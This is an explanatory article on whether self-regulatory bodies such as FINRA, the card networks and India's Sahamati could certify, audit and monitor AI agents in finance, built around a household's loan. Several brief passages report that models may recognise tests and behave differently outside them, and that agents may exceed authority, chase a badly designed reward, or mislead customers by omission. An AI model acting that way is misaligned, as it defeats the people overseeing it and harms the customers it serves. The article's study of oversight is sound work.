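# Industry self-regulatory bodies as overseers of deployed AI agents

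## Self-regulatory bodies, certification and audit: the background

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, formed or funded by the firms in an industry, that writes and enforces rules for them. US stockbrokers have worked under such bodies since the 1930s. Payment card companies run a comparable system for data security, and India recently recognised an SRO for the network that carries customers' financial records between institutions. Financial firms are beginning to use AI agents, software that can read accounts, give advice and move money with little human involvement. This raises the question of whether these bodies, or new ones like them, could certify and audit the agents in a way that outsiders would have good reason to trust.

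### How self-regulatory organisations differ

Skiles observed in *Self-Regulation in Financial Markets* that there is no internationally agreed definition of a self-regulatory organization (SRO). The fullest definition is in *Model for Effective Regulation* (2000), which a committee of SROs wrote for IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, to argue for their own usefulness. It defines an SRO as having authority, usually delegated by statute, to create, amend and enforce rules of conduct and to resolve disputes. But some bodies on the committee had no formal regulatory status and worked through codes of conduct and model contracts.

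Much of the variation among self-regulatory bodies is in their membership, sanctions and supervision. Membership may be compulsory or voluntary, and a member is any firm that the body's rules bind, whether by law or by contract. Sanctions range from a private reprimand through fines to expulsion, which matters much only if a firm needs its membership to do business. Some bodies are supervised by a public authority, called the supervising agency. The statutory backstop is that agency's legal power to approve or change the body's rules, to punish firms itself, or to discipline or replace the body.

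Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, distinguishes an SRO from voluntary self-regulation by its compulsory membership, statutory authority and government oversight. The wider usage of the term is more useful for comparing bodies, because it also includes those with weak supervision or none.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is strong on all three features. Every US broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for customers or on its own account) must join before it can sell to the public. FINRA can order restitution, and it can suspend or ban a firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

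The PCI Security Standards Council writes the payment card industry's data-security standards and qualifies the assessors, while Visa, Mastercard and the other card brands, together with merchants' banks, enforce the standards and decide on penalties (PCI Security Standards Council, 2021). A firm that wants to take cards has little choice but to comply. No agency supervises this system the way the SEC supervises FINRA.

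In India, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) licenses account aggregators, companies that pass a customer's financial data between institutions with the customer's consent. The RBI's *Recognition of Self-Regulatory Organisation for the Account Aggregator Ecosystem* (2026) made the Sahamati Foundation the sector's self-regulatory organisation under a 2025 RBI framework. The framework keeps membership voluntary, lets the organisation expel members but not fine them, and puts it under the RBI's oversight.

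### A deployed agent, and a loan

A deployed AI agent is an AI system in real use that plans and takes actions, such as fetching records or making payments, without a person approving each step. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, gives a similar definition and adds that agents pursue goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". The lack of predefined rules separates an agent from a standing order, which also moves money unattended but makes the same payment every month.

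Most current agents are built around a language model. Other software gives the model instructions, tools (such as a feed of bank data, a loan-comparison service or a payment interface) and permissions to use them. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

Suppose a bank offers its customers an agent. A household consents to share its account data, and an intermediary collects the records from the institutions that hold them and delivers them to the agent. The agent works out what the household owes and at what rate, searches for offers and recommends a cheaper loan. The household signs for the loan, and the agent makes the first payment under a permission the household gave at the outset.

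A "cheaper" loan can mean one with a lower rate, a lower monthly payment or a lower total, and these can conflict. Suppose a household owes 10,000 at 12% a year, with three years left to run. It pays about 332 a month and will pay about 11,957 in all. A new five-year loan at 10% would lower the monthly payment to about 212 but raise the total to about 12,748. An agent could recommend that loan and truthfully report a lower rate and monthly payment, even though the household would pay some 790 more overall. The loan might still be right for a household that cannot meet its bills this month. Whoever certifies the agent therefore has to decide beforehand what a good recommendation is.

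### Vetting a model and overseeing an agent

Much of the discussion of AI oversight concerns pre-release testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Thomas, for instance, imagines a rule that bars a developer from deploying a model that scores above some threshold on a biological-risk test until the model has gone through further safety tests.

The model behind a bank's loan agent might also run a programming assistant and a customer-service line. If the loan agent can only read accounts, its mistakes produce bad advice, but if it can also make payments, it can move money by mistake. An instruction to favour the bank's own products would change its recommendations without any change to the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes the general point that an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, so the developer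 of the underlying model cannot foresee them all. Its example is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better than its predecessor in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the Wall Street Journal.

An agent may also become somewhat different within days of passing its tests, because suppliers can change the model or the tools every week. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, records practitioners' complaints about keeping up with vendors' releases. It also notes that an AI system can respond differently to the same input, so a single successful test of the loan agent would be weak assurance even if nobody changed anything. Some models can also apparently recognise a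 test, so they may behave differently outside it.

Vetting models is still useful. Gardhouse and colleagues think that some problems, such as a model reproducing sensitive data from its training, are easier to fix once in the model than separately in every product that uses it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI developers, does not cover companies that only deploy other firms' systems, but it does state that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if the underlying frontier model has also been audited. If that is right, a bankers' SRO could examine everything inside its member firms and still depend on someone else's audit of the model.

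### Who could be answerable

At least four firms were involved in the household's loan. The bank is the deployer, the firm that uses the agent to serve its customers or staff, and it may not have built any of the technology.

| Firm | What it controls | A fault that could start there |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The underlying model and its updates | An update makes the model worse at comparing loan terms |
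| Agent provider | The instructions, the tools and the software around the model | The instructions rank loans by monthly payment alone |
| Deploying bank | The agent's permissions and payment limits, and the offer to customers | The bank sets no ceiling on what the agent may pay |
| Data intermediary | The delivery of records under the customer's consent | One of the household's debts is missing from the delivery |

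One company can fill several of these roles. A large bank, for example, might well build its own agent on a rented model. More than four firms can also be involved. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act assigns duties to model providers, system providers and deployers, but that the makers of the tools agents call often fall into none of these groups. In the loan example, the company behind the comparison service might be one of these toolmakers.

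They describe the result as a "many-hands problem", in which control and knowledge lie with different firms and none sees the whole risk. Suppose the household complains that the new loan costs more than the old one. The bank can see the payment, the agent provider has the instructions, the intermediary knows which records it delivered, and only the developer may know that the model changed the week before. An investigator will probably need information from each of them.

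### Certification, audit, accreditation and monitoring

The differences between these words matter for an agent that keeps changing, though people often use them interchangeably. Certification is a statement, made before or during use, that a system or firm has met a specified standard. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), reserves the word for statements by a third party. A certificate for the loan agent might state that it compares loans by total cost and never pays more than the household has authorised.

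An audit examines records, controls and behaviour to find out whether a firm or system meets a standard. It may lead to a certificate, a list of faults or a penalty. ISO/IEC specifies that the requirements come first, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. For the loan agent, an auditor might draw a sample of past recommendations, recompute the total cost of each loan, and compare every payment with the permission behind it. The public may assume a clean result covers more than the auditor agreed to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists this mismatch in its glossary as the "expectations gap".

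In accreditation, a higher body approves certifiers or auditors. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), it means assessing whether an organisation can do such work competently, impartially and consistently. Accreditation does not guarantee that an agent the auditor examines is good, or that any particular audit is done well. The card council's qualification of assessors is a form of accreditation in this sense, since the council approves the people who check merchants and leaves the checking to them.

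Continuous monitoring takes place while the system is in use. Rao and colleagues divide it into six kinds by what is monitored: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people fare when using it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society. For the loan agent, a monitor might flag a sudden rise in recommendations for one lender, or a payment made just after a model update that the agent would not have made before the update.

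Monitoring matters to certification because a system can change after it is certified. A system updated weekly would change about fifty times during a one-year certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "live certification", where a certificate stays valid only while its assumptions hold, and a material change triggers a downgrade or a review. Someone must then decide which changes are material. Adding a payment tool surely is, and rewording a greeting probably isn't, but a small revision to the model could be either.

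ISO/IEC standards classify checks by who does them. A bank that examines its own agent carries out a first-party check, even if it hires a consultant who works under its control. A second party has a user's interest in the outcome, such as a purchaser or a regulator acting for consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. SROs are hard to classify because an SRO is a separate organisation from the bank, but the bank may pay it fees and help to choose its board.

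### Five tests of credibility

Trust in an SRO's certificate or audit of the loan agent should depend on whether the SRO covers the right firms, has access to information, is independent, can impose serious sanctions, and is technically competent.

Reach means that the body's rules bind the firms whose choices shape what the agent does. FINRA has authority over broker-dealers and the people who work for them, but not over other kinds of financial firm. A body that oversees the bank deploying an agent may have no authority over the model's developer, except through any terms the bank can get into its contract with the developer.

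Access to information means being able to obtain the agent's instructions and permissions, a record of which model version was running, and logs of what the agent read and did. Companies that check AI systems told the UK government that lack of access was a barrier to their work. Firms under examination limit access partly because they worry about commercial secrets. The loan agent's logs also contain details of a household's finances, so the inspector needs a lawful and secure way to read them.

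Independence concerns who controls the inspector. ISO/IEC distinguishes it from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. An SRO can be free of any single member's control and still depend on its members as a group. This dependence raises the worry of capture, in which a rule-maker or enforcer comes to favour the interests of the firms it oversees over the public's. One common safeguard is the public governor, a board member with no material business tie to the members. The presence of public governors on a board does not show how much difference they make.

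A sanction is severe enough if a firm would rather comply than risk it. Expulsion from a voluntary body might only remove a logo from the bank's website, while an order that stopped its agent from making payments would leave it without the product. The same sanction can affect a small agent provider with one product very differently from a model developer for which all of retail lending is a minor market.

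Overseeing this agent requires technical competence in language models as well as in lending and payments. IOSCO's committee made an industry's intimate knowledge of its trade a central argument for self-regulation. That argument is plausible when brokers judge brokers, but less convincing for software that brokers and bankers buy from someone else. UK firms that do outside checks also report trouble finding staff with the full range of skills, according to the UK government.

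The tests can conflict. Engineers on loan from member firms would bring the SRO competence and probably better access, but would make it somewhat less independent. A statutory backstop could help with several of the tests. A legislature can require firms to join and hand over records, reserve board seats for public governors, and let the supervising agency punish a firm when the SRO will not. It cannot legislate competence, but it can fund the hiring of competent staff.

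## What securities and card-payment rulebooks let industry bodies do about AI agents

FINRA oversees brokerages under a federal statute, and the card networks oversee merchants through contracts. Their rulebooks set out what they may demand of those firms, which can be much more than they demand in practice.

### How FINRA makes a rule

FINRA's staff, a member firm, an investor or the SEC can suggest a FINRA rule. The staff draft a proposal, estimate its economic effects and usually take it to advisory committees, including one for small firms and one for large firms. FINRA's board then decides whether to put the proposal out for comment, typically for one or two months, or to file it with the SEC straight away.

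SEC staff check a proposed FINRA rule change against the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and may ask for revisions, according to FINRA's outline of the process. The SEC publishes the proposal, generally for 21 days of comment, and has up to 240 days from publication to approve or disapprove it. In limited cases a change can take effect as soon as FINRA files it, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend it.

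SEC review is slow for software that may change every week, and the stages before it take time too. In spring 2025 FINRA published a proposal on brokers' outside activities, which drew more than 200 comments. The board approved a revised version in July, but staff were still preparing the SEC filing in December, according to FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026 (FINRA, 2025). A rule listing approved models would be unworkable on this timetable, but FINRA could write rules general enough to last through many software updates, such as one requiring brokerages to log every action their agents take.

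A notice that only reminds firms of their existing duties avoids most of this procedure, but it cannot add a duty.

### How FINRA examines a firm

FINRA examines about 1,000 member firms a year, according to its head of examinations, Reese, in *Strengthening Our Exam Program Through Innovation and Transparency*. Federal law generally requires a first examination within six months of a firm's admission. After that, the interval depends on risk. The longest interval was four years until 2026, when FINRA extended it to six for certain lower-risk firms. Its risk-monitoring staff follow firms between examinations and can decide that a firm needs an earlier one.

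FINRA now tells firms in advance which quarter to expect an examination. Examiners ask for data and for the firm's written supervisory procedures, which describe its controls. Since March 2026, firms have been able to ask for preliminary findings in writing during an examination, and most firms that stated a preference have done so.

Early findings are useful with an agent, because a fault in its instructions can affect customers every day until someone fixes it. Advance notice works less well, because a brokerage could correct an agent's instructions the week before the examiners arrive, probably more easily than it could change the habits of fifty brokers. The examiners would then need the agent's logs from earlier months to see how it had been behaving.

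### How a FINRA case runs

FINRA opens investigations after examinations, surveillance alerts, customer complaints, tips and press reports. Its main tool is Rule 8210, which requires member firms and their staff to hand over documents and give sworn testimony. Anyone who refuses risks a fine, a suspension or a bar from the industry. People outside FINRA's jurisdiction provide information voluntarily, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-17*.

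Once the staff have the evidence, they decide whether it shows a violation. If the violation is minor and hurt neither customers nor the market, they can close the matter with a cautionary letter, which is not formal discipline. For other violations, they normally send the firm a Wells notice listing the charges they intend to recommend, and the firm can argue against them in writing. FINRA recently extended the usual deadline for that reply to 30 days. *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (Eckert and Paredes, 2026), a review that FINRA commissioned, lists this among several changes in firms' favour, along with a meeting at the start of the case where the firm can ask questions and raise concerns.

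An office that takes no part in investigations must approve every settlement or complaint. Most cases settle. The rest go to a panel made up of a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two panelists drawn mainly from current and former industry members of FINRA's committees. The firm can appeal the panel's decision to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and then to a federal court, according to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*.

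FINRA does not enforce a panel's sanction during an appeal to its own council, so such sanctions are a poor way to stop an agent that is losing customers' money today. However, its rules allow temporary cease-and-desist orders in urgent cases, and it can skip the Wells stage when customer funds are at risk.

Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, wrote in a covering letter to the review by Eckert and Paredes that FINRA should consider whether a requirement is ambiguous enough to call for a new rule or guidance instead of discipline. It is often still unclear how rules written for human brokers apply to software, so a brokerage accused of supervising its agent badly would have a decent argument that FINRA should clarify the rule before punishing anyone under it.

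### Why the brokerage answers for the agent

Such a case would probably depend on FINRA's supervision rule, *3110. Supervision*. Each member must maintain a system for supervising its associated persons, roughly the people who work for it, and has "final responsibility" for that supervision. The system must be "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. Because this standard applies to the system's design, one bad recommendation from an agent would not by itself show that the brokerage had broken the rule.

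FINRA wrote its supervision rule with people in mind. A firm must investigate a broker's character and qualifications before applying to register that person, and must hold a compliance meeting with each registered person every year. A firm can't do either with an AI agent, and FINRA has no register of agents. But the firm's written procedures must also cover "the types of business" it engages in, whether a person or an agent does the work. A registered principal (a licensed supervisor) must review the firm's securities transactions, which should include those an agent places.

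Under the rule, when a firm inspects an office that sends customers' money to outside accounts, it must also test the procedures for these transfers. Those procedures must include a documented way to confirm the transfer with the customer, notify the customer or follow up. This seems to cover an agent that pays an outside lender from a brokerage account. But the firm can notify the customer after the money has gone, so the rule does not require anyone to approve each payment beforehand.

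The agent's developer is not a FINRA member, so FINRA cannot examine it, and Rule 8210 does not oblige it to answer questions. FINRA instead holds the brokerage responsible for its suppliers. Practices FINRA describes as effective include checking how a supplier uses generative AI, keeping an inventory of software versions, and assessing "fourth-party" vendors, the suppliers' own suppliers. If a brokerage buys an agent from a provider that rents its model from a large AI company, the AI company is a fourth party. A small brokerage may have no contract with the AI company and very little bargaining power over it.

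### What FINRA has told firms about agents

FINRA has maintained since June 2024 that its existing rules cover AI. Its main statement of this position is Regulatory Notice 24-09, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024). The rules apply whether a firm builds a tool or gets it from a supplier, including as a feature of a product the firm already uses. Firms should evaluate a tool before they deploy it. FINRA's standards for the content of communications apply to a chatbot's messages as they do to a broker's. A firm that finds a rule unclear can ask FINRA for an interpretation.

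FINRA's oversight report for 2026 discussed agents in more detail. FINRA warned that an agent might exceed the authority its user meant to give, that its multi-step reasoning might be hard to trace, and that a badly designed reward could lead it to make decisions that harm investors. It invited firms to consider where to keep a human in the loop and how to restrict what an agent can do. For generative AI in general, it suggested storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was in use and when. An outside auditor of the loan agent would need similar records.

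FINRA's guidance on AI remains a set of suggestions. FINRA stated in both the 2024 document and the later report that it was creating no new requirements, and some of its wording has softened. In 2024 it wrote that a firm using generative AI for supervision should have procedures that address the model's reliability and accuracy. In the later report, it wrote that the firm's procedures "may consider" reliability and accuracy.

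In a January 2026 post, Ruppert listed six types of agent that member firms were beginning to explore, including agents that investigate fraud and agents that devise and execute trading strategies. The post carried the same disclaimer, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) noted that there had been no formal rule changes yet.

FINRA published its report for 2027 on December 7, 2026. A quarter of member firms have told it that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The suggested safeguards are much more concrete than before and include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access for agents to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A brokerage that took the last suggestion literally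 could let an agent recommend the household's loan but not make the first payment.

FINRA does not certify AI agents. It has published no standard for them to pass, does not approve them before firms use them, and has made no binding new rule about them. The closest thing to such a rule is a July 2026 proposal to change how brokerages supervise and review their communications with retail customers, partly because of AI. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026) calls it one of the most significant modernisations of its kind in over a decade. FINRA issued the proposal as a request for comment, with the SEC stage still to come.

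The existing rules are binding, however. A brokerage whose agent misled customers could face a case under the supervision rule or the communications rule. Ignoring the suggestions about logs and shutdown would not in itself break a rule, though an examiner might well ask what the brokerage had done instead.

### Card payments: a rulebook made of contracts

Merchants follow the card networks' rules because of a chain of contracts. A network such as Visa licenses banks to take part. An acquiring bank, which collects card payments for merchants, accepts the network's rules as a condition of its licence and writes the relevant ones into its contract with each merchant. The merchant often has no direct contract with the network. The banks that issue cards to customers also accept the network's rules.

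The card industry's data-security standard, PCI DSS, binds merchants in the same way. It sets requirements for protecting card data, including encryption, access to systems, logging and security testing. Large merchants generally undergo a yearly assessment, while many small ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire. The PCI Security Standards Council accredits outside assessors and can withdraw their qualification, but merchants choose and pay their own assessors. A passed assessment is evidence about the controls the assessor examined, and some merchants have suffered breaches after passing.

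The card network charges penalties to the acquiring bank, which recovers the money from the merchant under their agreement. The bank can also end the agreement. If it drops a merchant for serious violations, other acquirers may refuse that merchant too, since they can look it up on a shared list of terminated merchants. For a shop that depends on card sales, this could be as serious as expulsion from FINRA would be for a broker.

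The SEC can overrule FINRA, but no agency has a similar role in card-payment security. PCI DSS can change without agency approval, and a merchant cannot appeal a network's penalty to an agency, though it can negotiate with its bank or sue over the contract. If a network chose to overlook a violation by a valuable customer, no agency would step in to impose the penalty.

PCI DSS applies to an AI agent that stores or transmits card numbers much as it does to any other payment software. An assessor would check whether the agent keeps the numbers safe, but the standard doesn't cover whether its purchases are sensible.

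### How a paying agent proves its authority

The networks have been building separate schemes for agents. Visa launched Intelligent Commerce in April 2025 and its Trusted Agent Protocol that October, and Mastercard introduced Agent Pay the same year. *Agentic AI in Payments* (Griffin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) reports that both networks' systems have processed agent-initiated payments in production since December 2025. Mastercard's scheme uses "Agentic tokens". A payment token works only under set conditions and stands in for a card number, so an agent can pay without holding the number itself.

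Google and a group of payment companies announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. It is an open technical design that anyone can adopt, and its documentation details what such a scheme checks. Its central object is a mandate, a cryptographically signed record of what the user has authorised.

When the user is present, the agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs it as a promise to fulfil the order. The user sees the cart on a "trusted surface", an interface outside the agent's control that asks for consent. Once the user authenticates and approves the cart, this produces a signed checkout mandate, which the merchant can keep as evidence for disputes. A separate payment mandate goes to the firms that handle the payment, and may also go to the network and the card issuer. The issuer can learn that an agent is involved and ask the user for further proof before approving the charge.

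If the user wants the agent to buy something later, the user signs a mandate that sets conditions instead of one for a finished cart. AP2 gives the example of two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The mandate stays open while the agent looks for tickets and closes once the agent determines that it can meet the conditions. A merchant that doubts it can fulfil the request may ask the user to return and confirm.

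In that example, any firm in the chain can compare the price with $1,000, but deciding whether seats are "close to the main stage" takes judgement, and the agent initially makes that judgement. The signature proves that the user asked for seats close to the stage, which would help the user in a later dispute, but it does not prove that the agent bought such seats.

These schemes verify that the agent may use the payment credential and that the user authorised the purchase or a set of conditions for one. A strict spending limit also usefully constrains the agent's behaviour, and a network could vet an agent's provider, on whatever terms it chooses, before admitting the agent. But the check on each payment doesn't establish whether the agent gave good advice or searched the market honestly.

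AP2's designers argue that signed proof of intent directly addresses the risk that an agent misreads a request or invents product details. This proof should help when the error is visible in the cart, but it won't help much if the agent has already misled the user about which product to buy. The protocol also doesn't determine who pays for a mistake. It supplies evidence that the payment networks can use when they settle liability under their own rules.

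Griffin and colleagues want more than this for payments between businesses. Their paper proposes "Agent Mandate Credentials", which would link an agent to a verified organisation and to the powers that organisation delegated. Software would enforce the limits while the agent runs. The paper comes from GLEIF, a foundation that runs a global system of company identifiers, and GLEIF has a stake in the idea because the credentials would be built partly on that system. Griffin and colleagues also see a practical problem with certifying agents one at a time, because agents may work in groups and exist only briefly, and a scheme that needs a third party to issue a new credential at each step may struggle to keep up.

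### The household's loan under both rulebooks

FINRA has no authority over the bank in the original example, so in this version a brokerage offers the agent and makes the "cheaper" loan, secured by the household's shares. The agent tells the household that its monthly payment will fall to 212 but not that the total it pays will rise by about 790.

FINRA's content standards require communications to be fair and balanced, so the brokerage could face discipline over that message. FINRA could demand the firm's records of the conversation and ask who had reviewed the agent's instructions. If an update to the underlying model caused the problem, FINRA would have to rely on whatever information the brokerage could get from its supplier.

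The card rules would apply to the bank's loan if the agent paid the first instalment with the household's debit card, under a signed mandate to pay this lender up to 212 a month. The lender would be the merchant. Every check would succeed, because the agent is the right one, the household signed the mandate, and the amount is within the limit. The mandate would give the other firms grounds to refuse a payment of 2,120, but they would not notice the extra 790 over the life of the loan, since it breaches no term of the mandate.

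| Test | FINRA, if a brokerage runs the agent | Card rules, if the agent pays by card |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Partial: the brokerage, but not the agent provider or model developer | Partial: the banks and the lender, plus an agent provider that joins a scheme or handles card data |
| Access to information | Strong for the brokerage's records and staff, voluntary for outsiders | Good for payments and card security, weak for the agent's instructions and advice |
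| Independence | Partial: industry panelists, but SEC approval of rules and a right of appeal to the SEC | Weak: the networks set and enforce their own terms |
| Sanctions | Pass for the brokerage, nothing direct for the developer | Pass for firms that depend on cards, little for a developer outside the chain |
| Technical competence | Not established for AI agents | Pass for payment security, not established for advice |

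The public authority makes the most difference in the independence row. If FINRA wanted to exempt its largest members' agents from a logging rule, it would have to file the change with the SEC, which would publish it and could refuse it. A card network could put a similar exemption into its own terms without asking anyone, although competition law might constrain it.

Competence is harder to judge from documents. FINRA requires brokerages to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their supervisors are qualified, but a supervisor with long experience of margin lending can have no experience of language models. Reese writes that FINRA plans to use AI to speed up its analysis of firms' written procedures. That may build some useful skill within FINRA, though reading a brokerage's description of its controls is much easier than testing the agent. On the card side, an assessor could confirm that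 the agent's provider encrypts the household's card number without having a view on whether the household should have taken the loan.

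## India's bodies for financial data sharing and payments

In India, the household's agent would read accounts through one network and pay the lender through another. Sahamati, a non-profit company, writes working rules for the network that carries account records. The bank-owned National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the main system for instant payments, and neither body sees the whole transaction.

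### How a record reaches a lender

The account aggregator network connects data holders, such as banks, insurers and funds, with data users, such as lenders and investment advisers. Holders and users have no direct link, so every record passes through an aggregator.

Sahamati drew up the original participation terms, which set out the steps. The household registers with an aggregator, for example with a mobile number. The aggregator asks the household's banks which accounts match that number, the household picks the accounts to link, and each bank confirms the household's identity for itself. The bank that runs the loan agent then sends a consent request through the aggregator. No data moves unless the household agrees. Once it agrees, the aggregator forwards the consent to the data holders, which verify it, encrypt the records and release them for delivery.

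The aggregator cannot read the records it carries, because the data holder encrypts them with key material from the data user. Sahamati's *AA Uniform Code of Conduct* (2022) requires the aggregator to delete its copy on delivery, or after six hours if nobody collects it. This is good for privacy, but an aggregator will not notice if a record is incomplete.

The current code of conduct, which Sahamati (2026) issued in July, explains what a consent covers. A consent has more than 15 fields, including data type, purpose, frequency and duration, and the household can always revoke it. Each consent has one purpose, so a lender that wants to assess a borrower and later monitor the loan needs two. The data user also declares how long it will use the raw data, perhaps 24 hours for a loan application, after which it may only archive the data.

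An agent with a long-term memory could easily break that time limit by saving the household's transactions in its notes and consulting them a month later. The network would have no trace of this because the agent would send no new request.

On October 30, 2026, India's Account Aggregator network had 16 aggregators, 177 data holders and 1,212 data users, according to IANS's *New fee-sharing, reconciliation rules kick in for India's Account Aggregator network* (2026). It had carried more than 7 billion data shares under some 620 million consents. The number of data users had grown by more than a fifth since March, when the Department of Financial Services put it at 989. In the year to March 2026, lenders used the network for an estimated 36.8 million loans, which made up 8.4% of India's retail and small-business lending by value, according to IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem drives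 Rs 3.82 lakh crore loans in FY26* (2026).

### What the RBI's recognition added

Sahamati published its first code in 2022, before it had official status. The RBI invited applications for an SRO in March 2025 and recognised Sahamati on June 5, 2026. Sahamati's chairman, R. Gandhi, is a former deputy governor of the RBI (Sahamati, 2026).

Under the Reserve Bank of India's framework, the SRO gets its powers over members from the agreements they sign. Membership is voluntary, but the SRO must keep at least 25 data holders and 25 data users as members or risk losing its recognition. At least a third of the board, including the chair, must be independent, with no active association with firms in the network. These directors are close to what this reference calls public governors, although the word "active" seems to allow someone who recently left a bank. People from the industry can fill up to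 two-thirds of the seats, but aggregators may nominate at most a quarter of the board. Nobody may hold 10% or more of the SRO's shares.

The SRO needs a net worth of only 20 million rupees (roughly $200,000), which would pay for few people able to test language models. It can counsel, caution, reprimand, suspend or expel a member, but it cannot fine one.

The framework partly makes up for the lack of fines by requiring the SRO to promptly tell the RBI and the other financial regulators if it learns that a member has broken a law or a regulator's rule. Those regulators can impose penalties, which could hurt a bank much more than a reprimand would. However, the duty to report does not cover breaches of the SRO's own code, and an agent that gives poor advice may not have broken any regulation.

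The RBI can give the SRO directions and inspect its books at the SRO's expense. If it finds that the SRO is harming the public interest, it must revoke the SRO's recognition after a hearing. But the framework does not require the RBI to approve a code before it takes effect, whereas the SEC generally must approve FINRA's rules first. Sahamati could therefore change a rule about agents much faster than FINRA could, with less chance for outsiders to object beforehand. A common register of agents, however, would probably need the RBI's prior approval because it would be shared infrastructure.

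The network's technical rules come from the public sector. ReBIT, a technology company that the RBI owns, writes the specifications that every participant must follow. It also sets deadlines. In November 2026 it brought forward the deadline for participants to support interoperability by a month, to December 1. Interoperability lets a customer of one aggregator have records pulled through any aggregator. Some aggregators had asked for the change because a gap between the interoperability deadline and the start of a new pricing model could have favoured larger firms, according to a source cited in Business Standard's *Cutoff for interoperability in account aggregator network now December 1* (2026).

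The RBI has less complete authority over Sahamati's members, because insurers, securities firms and pension funds also use the network and answer to other regulators. If an insurer's AI agent misused customers' records, the RBI could press Sahamati to act, but the insurance regulator would have to punish the insurer.

The framework's most promising term for overseeing agents may be that the SRO's code should bind members "along with their outsourced entities like technology service providers". FINRA can only hold a brokerage responsible for its suppliers, whereas Sahamati offers these companies a form of associate membership under published terms (Sahamati, 2025). An agent provider that signed up would have a contract with the SRO, but the developer of the underlying model would not unless it signed up too.

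### Suspension and expulsion

Sahamati runs two services that the network depends on, which makes expulsion a stronger threat than it might be at a voluntary body without them. Its central registry is a directory of participants' network addresses and encryption keys. Its token service issues short-lived passes that one firm's system shows to another's. Sahamati may deny tokens to a suspended member and hide an expelled member from the directory, under disciplinary rules it adopted before its recognition (Sahamati, 2025). A bank sanctioned this way would have trouble getting any records for its agent.

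Sahamati's disciplinary procedure is fairly quick. A panel of at least three people from its membership committee, none with a conflict of interest, hears the case. The member has 15 business days to answer the charges, or two business days in an urgent case if three-quarters of the committee agree. The panel must decide within 45 business days of the notice. It can issue interim orders, and a suspension stays in force during an appeal unless the appeal panel lifts it. FINRA's sanctions don't take effect during an appeal to its own council, so Sahamati's rules are better suited to an agent that is still misusing data.

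Sahamati's rules do less to protect against favouritism. The appeal panel comes from the same committee as the first panel and includes the committee's chair. The appeal panel's decision is final within Sahamati, and the rules provide no appeal to the RBI, though regulators and courts keep their own powers over the member. Sahamati sends its decisions to all members, but the rules do not require it to publish them.

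Expulsion is harder to use against large members. A financial institution regulated by the RBI that joins as a data user must also supply data if it holds any of the relevant kinds. If Sahamati expelled a large bank over a faulty agent, other lenders could lose access to the records of that bank's customers, most of whom would never have used the agent. The RBI has ruled out fines, which would be a natural penalty between a reprimand and a suspension. The bank could also leave with 60 days' notice under the membership terms of Sahamati (2025), but the RBI would still supervise it.

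### What Sahamati certifies

Sahamati already has a certification scheme, and its code makes certification mandatory for members. The page Sahamati's *Certifier* lists tests in four areas:

- security, including who may access a system and how data is protected on the way
- the format of the messages between systems
- the format of the financial records
- the connection to the central registry

Sahamati approves the outside companies that run the tests, which is a form of accreditation. These certifiers must follow Sahamati's test plan exactly and may not add or drop scenarios on their own. This makes certificates comparable, but a certifier that noticed something odd about a bank's loan agent would have no test in which to record it.

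These tests check only technical conformance. A bank can pass if its systems exchange valid messages, even if its agent recommends bad loans. The tests also do not establish that a data holder has sent all the records it should, since a file that is missing an account can still have a valid format.

The 2022 code proposed expanding certification to include audits of data governance, meaning how firms handle the data they receive. Sahamati removed that proposal in February 2024, along with other guidelines still under discussion. The current code still defines certification as a technical guarantee.

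According to the certification page, a certificate lapses when the firm makes any change to its software, even to fix a bug. Sahamati relies on the firms to find such changes. Each quarter, a firm is supposed to rerun the test tool and declare that its live system runs the same software as the tested one. Firms were expected to run these self-tests under the 2022 code, but the current code only recommends them. A new version of the model behind a loan agent would probably pass the rerun, because the messages the agent sends to the network would look the same.

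Certifiers sell their testing tools to the firms they certify, at negotiated prices. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat gives reason to worry about such arrangements. Technology suppliers can also get their own systems certified and then resell certification to client firms through a single rerun of the tests. The tests leave little room for leniency because a message is either valid or invalid. Who chose and paid the certifiers would matter far more if Sahamati wanted them to judge whether an agent's advice was suitable.

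Sahamati can also learn from routine data, because its membership policies require members to let aggregators share totals on technical health, adoption and use (Sahamati, 2025). These totals could show that a bank's agent is suddenly requesting ten times as many records as before, but not what the agent recommended, because they contain no personal data.

### The draft framework for AI agents

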